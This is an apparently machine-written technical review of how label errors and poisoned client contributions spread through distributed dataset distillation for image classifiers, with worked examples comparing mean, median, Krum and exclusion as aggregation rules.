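# Mislabelled and poisoned client data in distributed dataset distillation: how the errors spread, and how bad contributions are found and removed

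## How several data holders build one distilled dataset, and where wrong labels enter

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. An optimiser adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images until a model trained on them performs nearly as well as one trained on the original set. Researchers call the result a distilled dataset (some papers say "condensed data") and give its size in images per class, or IPC. Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Dataset Distillation* (2018), where they compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 10.

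How closely a network trained on distilled data matches one trained on the full dataset depends on the task. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) trained a network on 50 synthetic images per digit and reached 98.8% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.6% using the full training set. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Accuracy there was 28.3% with one synthetic image per class, 53.9% with 50 per class, and 84.8% with the full training set. Methods have improved since, and *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) surveys several that work on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs.

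Often no single party holds all the original data. Li, Ogawa and Haseyama (2026), in *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation*, give the example of hospitals that share only distilled versions of their images. Each hospital is then a client that keeps its originals private and sends its distilled images to a server, which combines the contributions into a joint dataset. The set-up borrows from federated learning, in which clients keep their data and train one model together by sending model updates to a server, which averages them. There is a large literature on bad clients in federated learning but hardly any on bad clients in joint distillation. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026), a review, covers only one study in which clients exchange distilled data, and it describes the systematic study of this method as largely open.

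### Two ways to fit the synthetic images

Gradient matching starts from the observation that a dataset acts on a network only through the gradients it produces, that is, through the changes in the network's weights that training on it calls for. If the synthetic images call for the same changes as the real ones, training on either should lead to a similar model. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen minimise

$$\min_{\mathcal S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal S}(\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal D}(\theta_t)\big)\right].$$

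$\mathcal D$ is the real dataset and $\mathcal S$ is the synthetic one. $\theta_t$ is the vector of the network's weights after $t$ of $T$ training steps, and the initial weights $\theta_0$ are drawn at random from a distribution $P$. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over these random starts so that the synthetic images suit more than one network. $L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ and $L_{\mathcal S}(\theta)$ are the average classification losses on the real and synthetic data, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, summed over every output node of every layer, so it depends only on the gradients' directions. Between steps, the network trains on the current synthetic images.

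Distribution matching drops the training altogether. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass real and synthetic images through randomly initialised networks and make the average outputs agree:

$$\min_{\mathcal S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\vartheta,\omega}\; \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\| \frac{1}{|\mathcal D_c|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_c}\psi_\vartheta(A(x,\omega)) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal S_c|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S_c}\psi_\vartheta(A(s,\omega))\right\|^2 .$$

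$\mathcal D_c$ and $\mathcal S_c$ are the sets of real and synthetic images labelled $c$, $|\cdot|$ is the number of images in a set, and $C$ is the number of classes. The function $\psi_\vartheta$ is a network with random weights $\vartheta$ that turns an image into features, a shorter list of numbers. $A(\cdot,\omega)$ applies the same random crop or rotation $\omega$ to the real and synthetic images. Because the method doesn't need to train a network, it produced 500 CIFAR-10 images about 45 times faster than the best gradient-matching method at the time.

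Both algorithms work one class at a time and fix the label of each synthetic image in advance. For example, the optimiser compares a batch of real images labelled "cat" with the synthetic cat images, then adjusts the synthetic images. Neither algorithm checks whether the real images show cats.

Gradient matching can give a mislabelled image more weight than a correctly labelled one, whereas distribution matching counts every example once. Zhao and Bilen show that, in the last layer of a network, gradient matching is equivalent to matching an average of features, with weights that grow with the error of the network's prediction. For examples labelled $c$, the weight on output $c$ is $1-p_c(x)$, where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. Suppose a partly trained network gives real cats a 0.9 probability of being cats and gives a dog a 0.1 probability. A dog labelled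 "cat" then has weight 0.9 and each real cat 0.1, so one error counts as much as nine correct examples. A randomly initialised network predicts everything about equally badly, so the weights are about equal. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Dataset Distillation*, list the influence of large-gradient examples among the existing criticisms of gradient matching, for reasons unrelated to label errors.

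### Three ways to do it jointly

*One-Shot Collaborative Data Distillation* (Holland, Thapa and colleagues, 2024) states the joint problem formally. The dataset $\mathcal D$ is the union of $\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_n$, one part per client. The aim is still a small $\mathcal S$ that can stand in for all of $\mathcal D$, but the server may not access $\mathcal D$ and no client may access another's part. Existing systems solve this in three ways, which differ in what each client shares.

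In gradient sharing, clients send gradients and the server alone adjusts the images. *DistDD* (Wang and Wang, 2024) uses this design and adds a median over the clients' gradients as protection. In each round, the server sends out the current network weights. For each class $c$, a client computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of its examples with label $c$ and returns it. The server combines the clients' gradients for each class, computes the gradient on its synthetic images of that class, and adjusts those images to reduce the mismatch between the two. Since the loss is an average over examples, a suitably weighted average of honest clients' gradients equals the gradient on their pooled data.

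In each round, each client sends the server one gradient vector per class, but no images. A wrong label enters when the client sorts its examples into classes. If a dog image is labelled "cat", it joins the cat batch, and the client computes the loss with "cat" as the correct label. The resulting gradient is combined with those from the client's real cat images before it reaches the server.

In set averaging, the clients adjust the synthetic images themselves. In *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025), the server generates random synthetic images with fixed labels and sends the whole set to every client. Each client adjusts the set by gradient matching against its own data, using a private copy of the network, and returns the result. The server averages the returned sets pixel by pixel and sends the average back to the clients, repeating the process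 until accuracy settles.

Here the server does receive images, one version of the shared set from each client. Inspecting them is of limited use, because distillation aims for informative rather than realistic images, and because each version differs only somewhat from the set the server sent out. The wrong label enters during the client's matching step, which shifts the pixels of the "cat" images towards whatever the client has labelled "cat".

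With pooling, each client distils its own data and the server combines the resulting images. In *FedDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), clients distil each class separately by distribution matching. The server trains a model on the pooled images and sends the new weights back, and the clients distil again around those weights. In other systems, clients upload only once.

Each client sends the server a complete small dataset, labels included, so a wrong label can enter in two places. The client can distil from mislabelled originals, which yields "cat" images with dog features in them, or it can distil correctly and put a false label on the finished image. To handle such false labels, the server in *FedIDM* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) relabels the pooled images, then uses them to reject suspicious client updates. Pooling also keeps each client's images separate, so the server can trace,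 relabel or delete a bad one. With gradient sharing or set averaging, an error spreads thinly through every synthetic image of the class.

Pooling separately distilled sets gives a worse result than distilling the data together, even when every client is honest and careful. Training on a distilled set takes fewer steps than training on real data, so one synthetic step may have to match two real ones. For a loss shaped like a parabola with curvature $a$, and step size $\eta$, Li and colleagues show that the synthetic data then need curvature $2a-\eta a^2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and two clients with curvatures 1 and 3, the exact distilled sets have curvatures 1.9 and 5.1, which average 3.5. Distilling the two datasets together would have given 3.6. In experiments with distribution matching, they found that pooling added almost no such error when clients held similar data, and added some when the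 classes were unevenly spread. Joint distillation was more accurate in every case, even when both sets came from the same dataset, so poor accuracy from a pooled set is weak evidence of bad labels.

Holland and colleagues recover part of the lost accuracy with a compromise between pooling and gradient sharing. Clients send their distilled images together with the average features of each class, computed on random networks that the server specifies in advance, and the server uses these averages to refine the pool. On CIFAR-10, with 50 images per class and data split very unevenly among clients, this raised accuracy from 52.9% to 58.0%. However, mislabelled examples can then enter through the class averages as well as the distilled images.

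### Kinds of wrong label, and the clients behind them

Experiments mostly create label errors artificially. Under symmetric noise with rate $\rho$, each label stays correct with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise changes to one of the other $C-1$ classes, each equally likely. Under asymmetric noise, labels change to classes that could plausibly be confused with the true one. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (2026) gives the usual CIFAR-10 examples, in which cat and dog labels are swapped and truck labels become automobile.

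The pattern of label errors matters as much as their rate. Suppose there are $C=10$ classes of equal size, an error rate of $\rho=0.4$, and errors that do not depend on the image. Under symmetric noise, 60% of the images labelled "cat" are cats and about 4.4% come from each of the nine other classes. All ten class averages move towards the common centre, and the distance between the "cat" and "dog" averages shrinks to $1-\rho C/(C-1)$, or 56%, of its true value. If instead 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and 40% of dogs are labelled "cat", that distance shrinks to $1-2\rho$, or 20%. Distribution matching fits the synthetic images to these averages, so in the second case the synthetic cats and dogs have nearly the same target.

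Human annotation errors come from careless or tired labellers. They are partly systematic, since people confuse things that look alike, but they also concentrate on ambiguous pictures, a pattern that neither kind of artificial noise reproduces. Researchers study these errors with CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of two standard image collections labelled by human annotators. *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild* (2024) includes distillation experiments on both.

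Two further kinds are deliberate. In label flipping, a client relabels its training data, for instance by changing every "stop sign" label to "speed limit". In a backdoor attack, the client adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some examples and gives them a label of its choosing. Models trained on the result behave normally unless the trigger is present, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

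Three kinds of client may send bad contributions. An honest client with poor labels follows the protocol on flawed data. A data-only attacker also follows the protocol, but on data it has corrupted (data poisoning). If it only flips labels, it is limited to contributions that mislabelled examples can actually produce. The third kind of client is an attacker that skips the computation and submits arbitrary updates. Federated-learning researchers call this model poisoning, and often use the broad term Byzantine clients for participants that deviate from the protocol in any way.

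Arbitrary updates can look normal. In one attack tested by Yang and colleagues, the attacker averages the honest updates and shifts each coordinate by a small multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation, which keeps the forged update within the normal scatter. They assume the attacker can see the honest updates and controls up to half of the clients. Much weaker assumptions are enough to model a hospital whose annotator mislabels data through haste.

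The server cannot tell an honest client who confuses cats with dogs from a data-only attacker who swaps them in the same proportion, because both send the same numbers. Intent still matters for the remedy. The honest client's images are worth keeping once someone corrects the labels (repair), but the attacker may be excluded, meaning that the server discards its contributions for a round or permanently.

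### The standard rules for combining contributions

An aggregation rule is the formula by which the server turns $n$ contributions into one. Write the contributions as vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$, with $g_{i,k}$ for the $k$-th coordinate of client $i$'s vector. Four rules recur in the literature:

- The mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$, often with larger clients weighted more heavily.
- The coordinate-wise median is the vector whose $k$-th coordinate is the middle value of $g_{1,k},\dots,g_{n,k}$.
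- The trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining $n-2b$.
- Krum selects the single contribution $g_i$ with the smallest sum of squared distances $\|g_i-g_j\|^2$ to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of bad clients the server wants to withstand.

With the mean, one client can move the result as far as it likes by sending large enough numbers. The other three methods are forms of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying contributions. They depend on most clients being honest and on honest contributions being similar. If most clients make the same labelling mistake, the median reproduces it and treats the correct contributions as outliers.

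The four rules can be applied only when the coordinates of the clients' contributions match. Per-class gradients meet this condition. So do the sets in set averaging, because all clients start from one shared set, and pixel 100 of the third cat image is in the same position in every client's set. Arazzi and colleagues combine these sets with the plain mean. In pooling, one client's third cat image has no counterpart in another client's set, so a pixel-wise median would be meaningless. A server that pools has to judge whole images and their labels, or whole clients.

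### Uneven data and the Dirichlet parameter

Honest contributions lie close together only if the clients hold similar data, and real clients seldom do. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic see different diseases, and two clinics with similar patients may use different scanners. Researchers call such data "non-IID" or "heterogeneous". These differences are the main source of false positives when a server looks for outliers, because a client with rare but correctly labelled examples can send contributions as unusual as those from a client with bad labels.

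Experimenters usually split each class unevenly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways to divide a whole into shares. For each class they draw shares $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with density proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\beta-1}$ and give client $i$ the fraction $p_i$ of that class. A smaller $\beta$ makes the split more uneven. With ten clients, the average share is 10% for any $\beta$, but the standard deviation of the shares is about 9 percentage points at $\beta=1$, 12 at $\beta=0.5$ and 21 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, one or two clients typically hold most of a class. Xiong and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.5$ each of ten clients still holds about nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, in very different amounts.

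At $\beta=1$, which Wang and Wang describe as the even case, a client's share of a class varies by nearly as much as its average, so their mildest condition is already moderately uneven. The Dirichlet recipe also varies only how many examples of each class a client holds. It therefore does not reproduce the clinic with the different scanner, whose examples of a class look different from those of other clients.

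### Why errors cost more here than in training one model

Wrong labels can do more lasting harm in joint distillation than in federated training. In federated training, a bad contribution in one round pushes the model off course, but honest contributions in later rounds can partly correct it. The output is one model, which its owner can test and retrain. A distilled dataset is kept and reused. Wang and Wang propose it so that the server can repeatedly tune settings and search for network architectures without contacting the clients. Holland and colleagues add sharing it between parties and continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks while rehearsing old ones. Any errors that wrong labels introduce into the images then affect every model trained on them and every design choice made with their help. By that time the clients may have left, and the server has no original data to check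 against. This argument is weaker for systems such as FedDM, where clients distil anew in every round and the images are used to train one model.

Having so few images can also make each wrong label more harmful. At ten images per class, a distilled CIFAR-10 replaces 50,000 photographs with 100, so each synthetic image stands for 500 originals. If a client in a pooling scheme uploads ten images of a class and one has a false label, a tenth of its contribution to that class is wrong. One wrong label among the 5,000 original images of a class would have little effect.

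When the original data contains the errors, however, a smaller distilled set can be safer. *Trust-Aware Diversion for Data-Effective Distillation* (2025) reports single-machine experiments in which label noise did more damage as the number of distilled images per class rose. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and 50 images per class, two methods that match whole training trajectories lost more than 20% in accuracy. This is probably because a single image per class can hold little beyond what most examples with that label share, while fifty images can also reproduce the mislabelled minority.

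## What averaging, a median and exclusion do to ten clients' labels: a worked example

An invented example shows how far wrong labels move the synthetic images and how much of the damage each aggregation rule can undo. Ten clients each hold 500 images labelled "cat" and 500 labelled "dog". Seven clients have labelled everything correctly. In the other three, half the images labelled "cat" are dogs, but all the "dog" labels are correct. So 750 of the 5,000 images labelled "cat", or 15%, are dogs. Except where a source is named, the figures below are calculated from this example and are not experimental results.

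### Distribution matching: 15% of the way towards dogs

Distribution matching fits the synthetic cats to the average feature of all images labelled "cat". Write $\mu_{\text{cat}}$ and $\mu_{\text{dog}}$ for the average features of real cats and real dogs, and suppose that the mislabelled dogs are typical dogs. The target is then

$$0.85\,\mu_{\text{cat}} + 0.15\,\mu_{\text{dog}} \;=\; \mu_{\text{cat}} + 0.15\,(\mu_{\text{dog}}-\mu_{\text{cat}}),$$

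so the average feature of the synthetic cats moves 15% of the way towards dogs. The synthetic dogs keep their correct target, and the gap between the two classes shrinks to 85% of its true size.

Synthetic images can match the same average in different ways. A single synthetic cat has to take on the blended features, but with twenty, all of them could shift slightly towards dogs, or 17 could look like cats and three like dogs. The starting images may affect which happens, because Zhao and Bilen start each synthetic image as a randomly chosen real image with the same label. If the starting images for ten synthetic cats are randomly chosen from the 5,000 images, the chance that at least one is a dog is $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%.

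With pooling, each client fits its synthetic cats to its own average, so seven clients upload clean cats and three upload cats whose average lies halfway to dogs. The pooled average is still 15% of the way to dogs, but all of the error is in three tenths of the images.

### Gradient matching: 15% of the labels, 63% of the gradient

Gradient matching can do worse because it weights each example by the factor $1-p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label $c$. This factor comes from the gradient of the last layer. Output $j$ of that layer has a weight vector $w_j$ and gives an image the score $z_j = w_j\cdot h$, where $h$ is the image's feature vector. The network turns the scores into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For an example labelled $c$, the loss is

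$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the score $z_j$ is $p_j-1$ when $j=c$ and $p_j$ otherwise. Since $z_j=w_j\cdot h$, the chain rule multiplies this by $h$. Stacking the $w_j$ as the rows of a matrix $W$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = (p-e_c)\,h^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Row $c$ of the gradient is $-(1-p_c)\,h^{\top}$, and every other row is $p_j\,h^{\top}$.

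Suppose a partly trained network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on real cats and 0.05 on the mislabelled dogs, and that all feature vectors have the same length. In the average over all images labelled "cat", real cats contribute $0.85\times0.1=0.085$ to the cat row and the mislabelled dogs contribute $0.15\times0.95=0.1425$. Each mislabelled dog contributes 9.5 times as much as a real cat, so the 15% of images with wrong labels supply about 63% of the gradient magnitude at the cat output.

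Zhao and colleagues match only the direction of each row, so at this output the synthetic cats have to reproduce a blend that is 37% cat and 63% dog. The error is larger at the dog output. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 on real cats and 0.9 on the mislabelled dogs, the cats contribute 0.0425 and the dogs 0.135, so dogs make up 76% of the blend. That row is shorter than the cat row but counts equally in the matching loss.

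An untrained network gives all ten classes about the same probability, so the wrong labels supply only their 15%, just as in distribution matching. The share grows as the network learns to tell cats from dogs:

| State of the network | "Cat" probability on real cats | "Cat" probability on mislabelled dogs | Wrong labels' share of the cat-output gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 15% |
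| Early in training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 22% |
| Halfway | 0.70 | 0.10 | 35% |
| Well trained | 0.90 | 0.05 | 63% |
| Nearly perfect | 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% |

Researchers have found the same growth in ordinary training, without distillation. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove it for a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points. At the start, the factors are similar for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction of training. The factors then shrink for correct labels and grow for wrong ones, until the wrong labels dominate and the classifier memorises them. Liu and colleagues also show that the term $p-e_c$ enters the gradient of every layer of a deep network, not only the last. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) reports the same sequence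 in neural networks.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images a random wrong label and trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 15 and 20, the mislabelled images contributed as much gradient magnitude as the other 90% combined. Each mislabelled image therefore contributed, on average, about nine times as much as a correctly labelled one, close to the 9.5 in the example.

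They also found that the two groups' gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels. In ordinary training, the two gradients partly cancel because correctly labelled dogs lower the "cat" score of dogs while mislabelled dogs raise it. Matching one class at a time prevents this cancellation, because the correctly labelled dogs are all in the dog batch and their gradient doesn't affect the synthetic cats.

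Training the network on synthetic images can also limit the effect by lowering the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on Zhao and colleagues' synthetic images reached only 53.9% accuracy with 50 images per class. A misclassified image has a probability of at most 0.5 on its true class, so at that accuracy the average probability on the true class cannot exceed about 0.77. Replacing the example's 0.9 with 0.77 reduces the wrong labels' share to 42%. This limit hardly applies on MNIST, where accuracy was far higher.

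The over-weighting also limits itself. Once the synthetic cats have taken on dog features, a network trained on them classifies more dogs as cats, so the factor $1-p_c$ shrinks for the mislabelled dogs. If their "cat" probability rose from 0.05 to 0.5, their share would drop from 63% to 47%. The 63% is their share at one moment of training, and the finished images may be less dog-like than it suggests.

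### One coordinate under three rules

In gradient sharing, each client sends the server a cat gradient, and the server combines the ten. This example uses one coordinate of that gradient, from a deeper layer where cats and dogs produce values of opposite sign. The seven careful clients send 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1. The three mislabellers each send −0.5, which is the result if real cats contribute 1.0 on average and mislabelled dogs −2.0.

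If all ten clients' labels had been correct, the result would have been about 1.0. The mean of the ten values is 0.55. The median, midway between the fifth and sixth values in order, is 0.975, so the three bad values barely affect it. Excluding those three and averaging the rest gives exactly 1.0.

The error in the mean matters because it changes the gradient's direction as well as its length. The coordinates that separate cats from dogs shrink or change sign, while those common to both animals stay roughly the same, so the synthetic cats lose some of the features that distinguish them from dogs.

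Even in this favourable case, exclusion loses correctly labelled data that repair would have kept. Half of the three clients' "cat" images really are cats, so the server loses 750 of the 4,250 real cat images, or 18%. If it discards everything the three clients send, it also loses their correctly labelled dogs.

The median's protection ends abruptly, whereas the mean declines steadily and is about $1-0.15k$ with $k$ mislabellers. When six of the ten clients mislabel, the mean is 0.1, but the median has dropped to −0.5, the mislabellers' own value.

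### The same numbers from ten honest clients

The same ten numbers could also arise with no mislabelling, if the three clients that send −0.5 held a rare kind of cat, perhaps a hairless breed, that calls for different changes to the network. The joint dataset should represent all the clients' images, including those of rare cats, so the right value would be the average of all ten numbers, 0.55. The median would then be wrong by 0.425 and exclusion by 0.45. The table adds two other standard rules, the trimmed mean and Krum, both set to withstand three bad clients.

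| Rule | Result | Error if the three mislabel (correct value 1.0) | Error if the three hold rare cats (correct value 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Median | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9625 | 0.0375 | 0.4125 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Exclusion of the three | 1.0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Any rule that uses only these ten numbers must return the same answer whether the three clients mislabel or hold rare cats. The correct answers in the two cases are 0.45 apart, so the rule must be wrong by at least 0.225 in one of them. The best compromise is 0.775, which is wrong by 0.225 in both.

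Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn the same argument into a theorem about federated training. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of clients that may send arbitrary messages, and let $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. For any training algorithm, there are clients for which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$, whereas it would be zero at the true optimum. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, prove a similar bound and show that it is tight. In their analysis, training longer removes only part of the error. Both results allow bad clients to send arbitrary messages, so the bounds may be too pessimistic for a client whose only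 fault is wrong labels.

Treating unusual clients as bad ones can greatly reduce accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST digits with 20 clients, none of them an attacker. They made some digits much rarer than others and gave the clients different digits. Averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. With the data spread evenly, the median had reached 97.72%. They attribute the drop to models that learned only the two or three most common digits.

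The median's error also persists over many rounds. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three clients want a single number $x$ to equal 1, 2 and 10. Each client's loss is half the squared distance from its target, so the average loss is lowest at $x=4\tfrac13$. Training on the median gradient stops at $x=2$, where the middle client's gradient is zero and so is the median, even though the average gradient is still $-2\tfrac13$.

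Both groups propose ways to make the median fairer to unusual clients. Karimireddy and colleagues use "bucketing", which puts clients into random groups, averages within each group and takes the median of the group averages. Bucketing clients in pairs raised the median's accuracy on the uneven digits from 80.36% to 95.59%. Chen and colleagues add random noise to the gradients, which brings the expected median closer to the mean as the noise grows.

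In the ten-client example, however, this fairness weakens the protection against mislabelling. When the server pairs the clients at random, the three unusual ones land in three different pairs two thirds of the time. Three of the five pair averages are then about 0.25, so the median of the five is too. Otherwise, two of the three share a pair and the median is about 1.0. Over many rounds the result averages about 0.5. That is close to the correct 0.55 if the three clients hold rare cats, but about as bad as the plain mean if they mislabel. The theory behind bucketing covers pairs only when fewer than a quarter of the clients are bad.

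The server needs more than these ten numbers to tell mislabelled dogs from rare cats. The rest of the gradient may help. Mislabelled dogs put dog features in the cat row, and the server can compare these with the gradients that other clients send for "dog". A hairless cat should resemble dogs less, but the comparison would fail for a cat breed that does look like a dog.

### When all ten clients make the same error

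In the final case, the same 750 mislabelled dogs are spread evenly, so each client has 75 among its 500 "cat" images. This could happen if all ten used the same labelling software or the same misleading instructions. Every client now sends about $0.85\times1.0-0.15\times2.0=0.55$. The mean and median are both 0.55 instead of the correct 1.0, and there is no outlier to exclude.

The number of wrong labels is the same as in the case where the median returned 0.975. The median was protected there because the errors were concentrated in a minority of clients. If one of the ten clients now corrects its labels and sends 1.0, a server that excludes outliers discards the only correct contribution.

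Wang and Wang tested a similar case, giving every client some wrong labels in a consistent pattern. They report that a median helped, though the arithmetic here gives no reason to expect that. If all clients make the same error at the same rate, joint distillation amounts to distilling one mislabelled dataset on a single machine, and *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild* reports that distilled images tend to absorb patterned errors such as swapped cat and dog labels.

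## Wrong labels in distillation on one machine: what is filtered out, what is copied, and methods that correct it

The evidence that distillation copies patterned errors comes from single-machine experiments, in which one party holds every image and label. Cheng, Chen and colleagues ran such experiments for *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild*. They mislabelled part of a dataset, distilled it, trained a small network on the result and measured the network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images. For comparison, they trained a network on the full partly mislabelled dataset, without distilling it. They tested three distillation methods (DATM, DANCE and RCIG) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes with 500 training images each) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

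DATM matches training trajectories. A teacher network trains on the real data and saves its weights along the way. A student network starts from the saved weights $\theta^*_t$ and takes $N$ training steps on the synthetic images, which the optimiser adjusts to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ are the student's final weights and $\theta^*_{t+M}$ are the teacher's weights after $M$ further steps on real data, with $M$ much larger than $N$. A loss of 0 means the synthetic images reproduced that stretch of training exactly, and a loss of 1 means the student ended as far from the target as it began. DATM matches early stretches when the distilled set is small and later ones when it is large.

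DANCE is a form of distribution matching. It computes features with a blend of a randomly initialised network and a trained one, and it also adjusts the synthetic images so that a trained network is more likely to classify them correctly. RCIG adjusts the synthetic images until a model fitted to them has a low loss on the real data.

### Scattered errors fade and consistent ones stay

Cheng and colleagues tested symmetric noise at error rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and found that distillation undid much of the damage. At the two highest rates on CIFAR-10, training on one distilled image per class gave better accuracy than training on all 50,000 photographs with their noisy labels. With asymmetric noise, most distilled sets did worse than the whole noisy dataset, and only DATM matched it, when the distilled set was large. On the human-labelled CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, distillation helped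 when about 40% of labels were wrong but did poorly when 9% were.

They published these results as curves, but *Robust Trajectory Distillation*, by some of the same researchers, gives numbers for the same three methods. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and the column headings give the number of distilled images per class.

| Wrong labels | Whole noisy dataset | RCIG, 50 | DANCE, 50 | DATM, 50 | DATM, 1,000 |
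|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.1 | 71.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 81.9 |
| 40% symmetric | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| 20% asymmetric | 80.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| 40% asymmetric | 71.1 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 |
| 9% human | 82.5 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
| 40% human | 67.1 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 75.3 |

These results support most of the earlier claims, but not all. Cheng and colleagues report that at 20% symmetric noise, training on fewer than 50 distilled images per class gives higher accuracy than training on the whole noisy dataset. In the table, all three methods are at least four points below that baseline with 50 images per class, and only DATM exceeds it, with 500. For CIFAR-100N, the paper reports that every method beat the whole dataset with fewer than ten images per class, but in the later figures none of the three exceeds the whole dataset's 44.4%,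 even with 50. DATM also needs 1,000 images per class, a fifth of the original dataset, to reach its best scores.

Symmetric noise fades because the errors have little in common. In a balanced ten-class dataset with an 80% error rate, 20% of the images labelled "cat" are cats and each of the other nine classes supplies 8.9%, so cats are still the largest group. This remains true as long as the error rate is below 90%. A small distilled set keeps mostly the features that this largest group shares, whereas a network trained on the whole dataset can memorise the individual errors.

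Consistent labelling mistakes form a common pattern in the data. With 40% asymmetric noise, for example, the images labelled "automobile" consist of 5,000 automobiles and 2,000 trucks, so a distilled set that summarises them faithfully will include truck features.

Asymmetric noise is worse for distillation than the nominal rates suggest. In these experiments, it changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so a rate of 40% means that 20% of all labels are wrong, the same share as with 20% symmetric noise. Yet DATM with 1,000 images per class beat training on the whole noisy dataset by 5.8 points in the symmetric case and by only 0.3 in the asymmetric one.

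Cheng and colleagues explain the asymmetric results partly by the resemblance between the confused classes, but consistently mislabelling one class as another seems to be enough, even when the two don't look much alike. Kim and Song (2025), in *Robust Dataset Condensation using Supervised Contrastive Learning*, moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the next class in the list, so that 40% of horses were labelled as ships. Gradient matching then produced ships with horse-like legs. With IDM, a distribution-matching method, and 50 images per class, accuracy was 60.2% with clean labels, 45.6% with 40% symmetric noise and 34.9% when the same number of labels were moved to the next class.

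Outperforming ordinary training on the whole noisy dataset is also a weak test of distillation, because ordinary training does little to resist wrong labels. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, using all the images and a loss function designed for noisy labels. Part of that score probably reflects a stronger network, since the small network common in distillation research reaches only about 85% with clean labels.

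With a stronger network, training on a distilled set may give lower accuracy than training on the whole noisy dataset. Kim and Song used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and distilled at most 50 images per class. At 40% symmetric noise, the whole noisy dataset gave 64.8% accuracy and their best distilled set gave 59.6%. None of their distilled CIFAR-10 sets beat the whole noisy dataset under any kind of noise. Whether distillation is a good way to remove label errors therefore depends on the network, the size of the distilled set and the errors themselves.

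### Two formulas for size and error rate

How many images should a party distil from a noisy dataset? Cheng and colleagues propose a limit. For a balanced dataset $\mathcal D$ with $C$ classes and symmetric noise at rate $\rho$,

$$\text{IPC}\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal D|\,(1-\rho)}{C}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of correctly labelled images per class. For CIFAR-10 it is 4,000 at 20% noise, 3,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 80%. The paper calls the formula a corollary but gives no proof and no theorem from which it follows. The formula rests on the reasonable idea that if a class has 3,000 correct images, 3,000 synthetic ones are enough to copy them all.

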